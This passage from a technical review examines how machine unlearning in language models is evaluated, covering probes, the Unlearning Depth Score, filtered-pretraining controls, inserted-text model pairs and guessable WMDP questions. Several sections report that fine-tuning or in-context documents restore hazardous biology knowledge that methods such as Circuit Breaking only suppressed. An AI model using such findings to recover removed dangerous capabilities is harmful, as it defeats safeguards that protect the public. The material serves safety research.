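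Unlearning tests also need a retain-only model. Random labels show what a probe can memorise, but a probe could also predict an author's birthplace from a name without the model having learned the fact. Running the same probe on a retain-only model measures how often this happens. Chen and colleagues specify both controls and test each probe on people who were not in its training data. If each person's random label is independent, the random-label probe can only guess on new people, so the retain-only comparison is more informative.

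Probing revealed little in either unlearning study. Dorna and colleagues read the eleventh of their model's 16 layers through an output layer trained on the retain set. The probed models performed very poorly on every metric. The probe had recovered almost nothing that could contradict the metrics, so 11 of the 12 got a robustness score of 0.99 or 1.0.

Chen and colleagues probed two layers each of the target model, the retain-only model and ten unlearned models. They report forgetting scores, where 1 means that the probe recovered nothing, and all 24 were between 0.946 and 0.999. The target model had trained on the forget set, so it served as a positive control, but it scored 0.993 and 0.996, slightly higher than the retain-only model's 0.984 and 0.993. Because the probe failed to detect the facts in the target model, high scores for the unlearned models are not evidence of forgetting. Chen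 and colleagues left probing out of their assessment of metrics for this reason, but kept it as a third of each unlearning method's model-side robustness score. That adds about 0.33 to every method's score and hardly affects the ranking.

### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee and colleagues use the target model itself instead of training a probe. The target model has learned the facts, so its later layers can decode them from an earlier layer's hidden states. The Unlearning Depth Score measures how much worse the target model predicts a fact when another model's hidden states replace some of its own.

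For each question, the evaluator gives the target model the reference answer and records the log-probability of every token that carries the fact, such as "Historical Fiction". The evaluator then runs the retain-only model on the same text, copies its hidden states at one layer into the target model at the positions that predict those tokens, and runs the target model's remaining layers. The average fall in log-probability is Δ₁, the baseline for that layer. A large Δ₁ means that the target model has information at that layer that the retain-only model lacks. The evaluator repeats this for every layer and keeps those where Δ₁ is above 0.05, on average about 11 of the 16 layers in the 1-billion-parameter model. Six of the 400 questions have no such layer, so the evaluator excludes them.

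The next step repeats the procedure with the unlearned model's hidden states, which gives a second fall, Δ₂. If the unlearned model has lost the fact as completely as the retain-only model, Δ₂ should be about equal to Δ₁. If it still holds the fact, the target model can read it from the copied states and Δ₂ should be near zero. The share erased at each layer is Δ₂/Δ₁, limited to the range from 0 to 1, and the score for the fact is

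score = sum of (Δ₁ × share erased) / sum of Δ₁,

taken over the layers kept. The weighting gives more influence to layers that hold more of the fact. The model's overall score is the average over all questions.

The table shows some of the layers for the IdkDPO model and the author who wrote historical fiction.

| Layer | Δ₁, retain-only states | Δ₂, unlearned states | Share erased |
|---|---|---|---|
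| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.000 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 |

At the last layer, the retain-only states make the fact's tokens about 5.5 times less likely on average, while the unlearned states make them only about 1.5 times less likely. These five layers alone give a score of 0.20, close to the 0.209 for all the layers kept. The Logit Lens, which skips the target model's later layers, scores the fact as completely erased at layer 13. The two methods agree at layer 15 because there are no later layers to skip.

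### Graded controls

Most tests of metrics use controls trained on either all of the forget set or none of it. Lee and colleagues also used models trained on part of it. TOFU's smaller forget sets lie inside forget10, so a model trained without the smallest one has still seen 90% of the forget10 questions, and a model trained without the middle one has seen 50%.

| Share of forget10 unseen | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
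|---|---|---|---|
| None (target model) | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.101 |
| 50% | 0.496 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| All (retain-only model) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The top and bottom rows are not evidence that the metric works. Copying the target model's states into itself should change nothing, and the retain-only model is its own baseline, so it scores 1 by definition. A second retain-only model trained with a different seed would have been a fairer test of the upper end.

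The middle rows are more informative. A perfect metric would give 0.10 to the model trained without 10% of the questions, so the 1B model's 0.153 is a little high. Averages of about 0.92 for unseen facts and 0.07 for seen ones would produce both of the 1B model's middle results. Seen facts might score above zero because two models trained separately represent the same fact slightly differently. Reporting seen and unseen questions separately would show whether these averages are right and whether the metric works for individual facts as well as on average.

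An overall score can hide large differences between question types. One model unlearned with IdkNLL, which trains a model to answer "I don't know", scored 0.076 overall, but it averaged 0.624 on yes-or-no questions and less than 0.05 on every other type. The few yes-or-no questions therefore contribute almost half of the overall score.

### Limits of the score

Capping the share erased hides over-unlearning. If Δ₁ is 1.0, the result is the same whether Δ₂ is 1.0 or 4.0. A badly damaged model could therefore get a nearly perfect score, as its scrambled hidden states would disrupt the target model's predictions even if they still held the fact. Lee and colleagues recommend checking utility alongside the score. Reporting how often Δ₂ exceeds Δ₁ would be a more direct warning of over-unlearning.

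The Unlearning Depth Score can change how unlearning methods rank. When Lee and colleagues measured privacy with membership attacks alone, NPO ranked second of eight with a combined score of 0.752 and SimNPO third with 0.733. Including the Unlearning Depth Score in the privacy measure reversed their order, with SimNPO at 0.722 and NPO at 0.710. NPO resisted the attacks better, but SimNPO had removed more of the facts internally. The gap is small in both rankings, and the comparison uses only one tuned model per method.

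Lee and colleagues also suggest that the score could replace relearning and quantization tests, because its combined robustness, 0.932, was the highest of the 20 metrics they compared. That result comes from only one small model and one benchmark.

A developer who cannot train a retain-only model can skip the baseline step, copy the unlearned model's states into the target model and average Δ₂ over all layers and questions. Across 150 unlearned models, ranking the models by this average had a correlation of 0.994 with ranking them by the full score, and 96.7% of the models moved by no more than ten places. However, the average has no fixed upper end, so a developer can use it to choose between unlearned models but not to decide whether the best of them has forgotten enough. An average Δ₂ of 0.8 might match that of a model that never saw the forget set or be far short of it.

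## Controls for knowledge learned in pretraining

A model learns TOFU's facts in a short final stage of training, so researchers need little compute to repeat that stage without them. They cannot do the same for knowledge learned in pretraining. WMDP, a widely used benchmark for unlearning hazardous knowledge, consists of multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. *ICCU* (2026) reports 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Researchers apply unlearning methods directly to off-the-shelf models, which can already answer some of the questions correctly. Another benchmark, RWKU, tests the removal of knowledge about 200 famous people.

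Retraining such models costs too much for most researchers, and often nobody knows which documents to leave out. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that facts and capabilities may come from unknown training records. RWKU supplies no forget set. WMDP supplies one, but models may have learned the answers from other data.

*SHRED* (2026) checked whether WMDP's forget documents contain the knowledge its questions test by searching them for long words from each correct answer. It found at least one match for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. Many matches were coincidences. For example, "special", from an answer about passwords, matched "specially" in a document about graphics memory. Only one of five inspected cybersecurity matches involved relevant knowledge, which led to an estimate that the documents cover 10–15%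 of the cybersecurity questions. Five matches are too few for a precise estimate, and the true share could be as high as a third. Even then, retraining without these documents would leave most of the cybersecurity knowledge in place.

### Pretraining on filtered data

The closest substitute for a retain-only model is one pretrained without any text on the dangerous subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained several such models with 6.9 billion parameters, along with a matching model on unfiltered text. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material. One run took about five days on 128 high-end GPUs.

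The simpler filter removed every document that contained at least two terms, such as "filoviruses", from a list of 6,178. The other filter passed those documents to a small classifier and removed only those the classifier gave more than about a 1% chance of containing the target knowledge. The table shows each combination of filters. The multiple-choice column uses 868 WMDP biology questions that are hard to guess from the options. For the column without options, the model is never shown the four answers together, and its choice is the answer to which it assigns the highest probability after an adjustment for length. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

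| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | Multiple choice (%) | Without options (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 |
| Term list | Term list | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 |
| Term list | Classifier | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 |
| Classifier | Classifier | 35.25 | 25.74 | 43.91 |
| Classifier | Term list | 36.75 | 25.19 | 43.16 |

Without answer options, all four filtered models score within sampling error of 25%, the score expected from guessing. They score higher on multiple choice, which could reflect either leftover knowledge or clues in the options.

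The filtered models match their twin in architecture, number of training tokens and training settings, but they lack more than the target knowledge. The term list removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage. Another version of the classifier filter removed only documents that the classifier rated at least 50% likely to contain target material, which amounted to 0.94%. By that standard, about eight in nine of the documents that the term list removed were probably harmless, so some of the fall in biology scores may come from losing ordinary biology. O'Brien and colleagues trained only one model for each combination, so differences of two or three points between filters may be noise.

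Filtering might also have removed practice with multiple-choice questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model on about 99,000 questions from other subjects. Both models gained about two points on the biology questions and stayed just under ten points apart, so lack of practice does not explain the gap.

Filtered models are also useful controls for relearning. O'Brien and colleagues compared them with models treated with Circuit Breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. After further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, the circuit-broken model quickly regained its score on the biology questions. The filtered model's score did not change, so the training itself had not measurably taught the subject. This is good evidence that Circuit Breaking had only suppressed the knowledge.

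The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt. They did well on 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers when the prompt included the abstract. They are therefore good controls for stored facts but not for the ability to understand and apply such facts.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried a version of the false-answer control at this scale. They had a language model rewrite WMDP's biology papers to contain errors, then mixed the altered papers into the final training stage. On most tests, this was more likely to raise a filtered model's score than to lower it. They suspect that the text made the model familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the questions, and that errors written separately for each document did not give it coherent false beliefs. A control trained on false text may therefore be worse than one that has never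 seen the subject.

### Model pairs that differ only in inserted text

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserts known text into a clean training set, whereas filtering tries to find all the target knowledge already in the data. The main release contains eight models: a standard and a perturbed version at each combination of two sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters) and two amounts of training data (100 and 500 billion tokens). The perturbed models were trained on the same data as the standard ones, plus the inserted book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions.

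Wei and colleagues first deleted 7,540 documents that matched the text they planned to insert. They then placed each insertion between two existing documents, so the models trained with and without the insertions saw nearly the same material in the same order. The insertions make up 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one. The models trained with the insertions did no worse on general tests, so overall ability is unlikely to explain differences in memorization.

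Each text appeared a randomly assigned number of times (0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256). The texts that never appeared form a holdout set that differs from the others only by chance. In the largest perturbed model, a simple loss attack on the biographies had the following AUCs.

| Times the biography appeared | AUC against unseen biographies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.538 |
| 4 | 0.652 |
| 16 | 0.897 |
| 64 | 1.0 |

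A model trained on a text only once is a weak positive control, because this attack can barely detect the text. Timing also matters, because when Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. Using that model as a positive control would penalise a metric for correctly detecting no memorisation.

Wei and colleagues tested three unlearning methods on the largest perturbed model, trying to remove half of the texts that had appeared 256 times while keeping the other half. A successful method would match the standard model on the removed half and the perturbed model on everything else, but none did. All three lowered performance on the removed texts, but also on similar texts that should have been kept. Explicitly setting the methods to preserve those texts did not solve the problem.

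The standard model is not a true retain-only model here, because it was trained on neither the half to be kept nor the half to be removed. This matters for the biographies, which follow a fixed template. A model retrained on only the half to be kept would have learned the template, so it might do better than the standard model on the removed biographies. The perturbed model's score on biographies it never saw may be a fairer target, since it reflects knowledge of the template but not of the facts.

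The design works only for deliberately inserted text, so a pair like this cannot show what an existing model would be like without the knowledge WMDP tests. An unlearning method also has much more to remove when a text is inserted 256 times than when a fact appears a few times on the web.

### Chance-level scores

Most WMDP studies have neither kind of control, so they compare the unlearned model with random guessing. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) treats accuracy near 25% as success because each question has four options. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) treats lower accuracy as stronger unlearning.

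A model that knows nothing about the subject can score much more than 25%. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. They also gave three language models the four options without the question, and the models scored 55%, 51% and 50%. All three chose the right answer on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions. Removing these leaves the 868 questions used in the earlier table.

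Even those questions contain clues. The published totals imply that the three models still get about 34%, 29% and 27% of them right without seeing the question. These figures probably understate how guessable the questions are, because the selection removed the ones that were easiest for these particular models. The filtered models could therefore have scored 34–37% on multiple choice with little or no target knowledge.

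| Model | All questions (%) | 405 answerable from options (%) | Other 868 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79 | 73.33 | 43.20 |
| Term list in both stages | 39.91 | 49.14 | 34.68 |
| Term list, then classifier | 41.16 | 56.79 | 33.87 |

Suppose an unlearning method lowers the unfiltered model's score on all the questions to 40%. This closes 46% of the gap between the original score and a 25% baseline, but 99% of the gap between the original score and the filtered model's 39.91%. A method that lowered the score to 25% would leave the model 15 points below one that never read the documents, which is over-unlearning. It could do so without removing any knowledge, for example by making the model always answer "A". *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) similarly notes that very different behaviours can produce the same multiple-choice result, and adds tests in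 which the model writes its own answer.

Removing guessable questions can also discard evidence of knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026) distinguishes cases where a model uses shallow clues, such as one option standing out from the rest, from cases where it works out the missing question and then answers it, which requires knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that the second kind is common, because filtering out biology text lowered scores by 17 to 24 points on the 405 guessable questions and by only about 9 on the others. If those 405 questions depended only on clues such as length, filtering should have made little difference. Keeping the guessable questions and comparing scores with a filtered model's may therefore reveal more than dropping them and comparing scores with chance.

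Clues can also affect tests of recovery. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 cybersecurity questions after an attack on unlearned models. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions where accuracy rose, but in only 14% of the other seven. With so few questions, this difference could be due to chance. Feng and colleagues found a clearer effect of format on WMDP's biology questions. Fine-tuning after unlearning restored the original model's accuracy when they scored the letter the model chose, but not when they scored the probability of the answer's text.

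### Tests that need no reference model

An evaluator without a suitable control can look for signs of training in the unlearned model itself. The split-half test by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, takes this approach. It measures the dependence between the outputs for two halves of the forget set with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion,

HSIC = Tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²,

where n is the number of examples in each half, K and L are tables of the similarity between every two outputs within each half, H subtracts the averages, and Tr adds up the diagonal of the result. HSIC should be higher for training data than for unseen data.

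The examples in one half have no natural partners in the other, so the test repeats the calculation for 200 random pairings. Averaged over all possible pairings, HSIC is approximately

(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) / n,

where s₁ and s₂ are the average similarities within each half. The average therefore depends on how spread out the outputs are, not on any link between particular examples in the two halves. The test may work because training spreads out a classifier's outputs for its training images. If so, an unlearning method that changes the spread for some other reason could mislead it.

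Zhang and colleagues applied the test to ResNet-18 models that had unlearned 10% of CIFAR-10. The last column of the table gives the share of 1,000-image samples from the forget set that the test classified as unseen. SalUn, Sparsity and Unroll are other unlearning methods.

| Model | Accuracy on forget set (%) | Membership attack success | Classified as unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 93.25 | 0.30 | 87.0 |
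| Random Labels | 98.63 | 0.29 | 84.0 |
| SalUn | 98.53 | 0.29 | 52.4 |
| Sparsity | 90.56 | 0.42 | 50.8 |
| Unroll | 99.21 | 0.30 | 3.0 |

The split-half test clearly separates Unroll from the retrained model, while the membership attack barely does. Random Labels is harder to interpret because it passes the split-half test almost as often as the retrained model, but its accuracy on the forget set is more than five points higher, which suggests that it still remembers some of those images. An evaluator would not see this conflict without the retrained model in the first row.

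The split-half test also needs examples known to be in the training data and examples known to be outside it, which are hard to find for a language model whose developer has not published its data. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) splits a pool of held-out examples into stand-ins for retained and unseen data, but an evaluator cannot confirm that the stand-ins for retained data were ever in the training set. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the forget set is a random sample. Hazardous biology papers share a subject, so a model's outputs for them may be unusually alike whether or not it trained on them.

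Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, use facts that the model never learned as the control. They taught small open models two sets of invented facts, then tried to remove one set. They measured the loss on each fact before teaching and after unlearning, and compared the change for forgotten facts with the change for similar facts that the models had never seen. For example, if the loss fell from 9.0 to 6.0 for a forgotten fact but only from 8.5 to 8.4 for an unseen one, the larger fall would suggest that the model still has some of the forgotten information.

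The comparison needs enough unseen facts. There are only 70 ways to rank four forgotten facts against four unseen ones, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. After correction for testing 20 unlearned models, a p-value must be below 0.0025 to count as significant, so no model could fail the test. With 16 unseen facts there are 4,845 possible rankings, and the smallest possible p-value falls to about 0.0002, which is below the threshold.

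Yang and Yeung checked the test on 45 combinations of model and seed, for which they also trained models without the forgotten facts. The test rejected the target model in all 45 cases and accepted the retrained model in 44. But a pass is weak evidence by itself. Only 28% of the 322 unlearned models that passed were statistically equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts. Lowering the score of every forgotten answer by a fixed amount, which left the knowledge intact, was enough to pass in 28 of the 45 cases. Adding their other checks, except relearning, reduced this to 12.

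They also tried adding fixed thresholds to the test for damage to retained knowledge and for recovery after relearning. The retrained model then passed every part of the test in only one of the 45 cases. The thresholds were too strict even for the target model, whose median loss on the retained facts was 1.20 against a threshold of 0.5. Without retrained models for comparison, these thresholds would have made it look as if every unlearning method had failed.

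On TOFU, the test rejected all 16 unlearned models for each of three seeds. The retain-only model's loss was between 0.5 and 2 on the forgotten facts and about 8 on the unseen questions, so no realistic amount of forgetting could make the two losses match. Yang and Yeung attribute this difference to facts that a model can infer from TOFU's style. The unseen questions may also have been a poor match for the forgotten facts, because a retain-only model has seen neither set and should have about the same loss on both if they have the same form.

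They prove that, under certain assumptions, an evaluator can choose a good unlearned model without a reference only if it can work out the retrained model's score from other measurements. For example, two cases could look identical to the evaluator even though the retained data imply the forgotten fact in only one of them. A retrained model would still know the fact in that case, so the right choice differs between the two, but the evaluator has to make the same choice in both.

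This method has a further problem with knowledge from pretraining. It needs a version of the model from before it learned the target facts, but an early pretraining checkpoint would also lack much of the model's general ability. The evaluator also needs comparable facts that the model never encountered, which are hard to find for famous people. The Unlearning Depth Score's fallback avoids both requirements, but it can only rank unlearned models.

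### Whether an unlearning claim needs a reference model

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use the term "machine unlearning" only for removing the influence of a specified dataset, judged against a model retrained without that data. They say that anyone who claims to have done this should name a reference model and say where it came from. If full retraining is infeasible, they recommend using the strongest available proxy and stating what it does and does not approximate. Their examples of proxies are a model with only its fine-tuning stage repeated, a smaller retrained model, and a checkpoint saved before the forget set entered training.

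These proxies all have drawbacks. An earlier checkpoint lacks everything the model learned afterwards. A smaller model may understate what retraining would leave behind, since Wei and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter models memorised text after fewer repetitions than their 1-billion-parameter models did.

Yoon and colleagues argue mainly that a low score on forget-set questions shows only what a model outputs under certain prompts. They imagine a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to remove that data's influence. The model could refuse every question from the dataset and still be much better at mathematics for having trained on it. A high score on new problems would not prove that the influence remains, because the model might have learned to solve them from other data. Only a comparison with a model that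 was never trained on the dataset can show how much of the ability came from it.

Matching a retrained model can be the wrong standard for dangerous knowledge, because the retrained model may learn the same things from the remaining data. A developer worried about misuse wants the capability to be absent even if a retrained model would have it.

Yoon and colleagues accept that this is a worthwhile goal but would call it suppression or alignment, and they classify WMDP and RWKU as tests of suppression. That settles the terminology, but a claim that a capability is absent still needs a control. The control shows what a model without the knowledge would score, and is not a target for the unlearned model. On WMDP's biology questions, that score appears to be about 40%, rather than the 25% expected from random guessing.

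The two goals also require judging resistance to relearning differently. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with suppression of the target knowledge throughout pretraining. Teaching that knowledge to the resulting models was substantially harder than teaching it to models trained with filtering alone. This resistance is over-unlearning if the goal is to match a retrained model, but an improvement if the goal is to stop someone from restoring a dangerous capability.

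Proving that a capability is absent is harder than showing that a model matches a reference, because the claim covers attacks that nobody has tried. O'Brien and colleagues note that their attacks give only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. Their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biology papers better than models with other safeguards. But none of the models they tested, including those that combined filtering with Circuit Breaking, withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the relevant abstract in the prompt.
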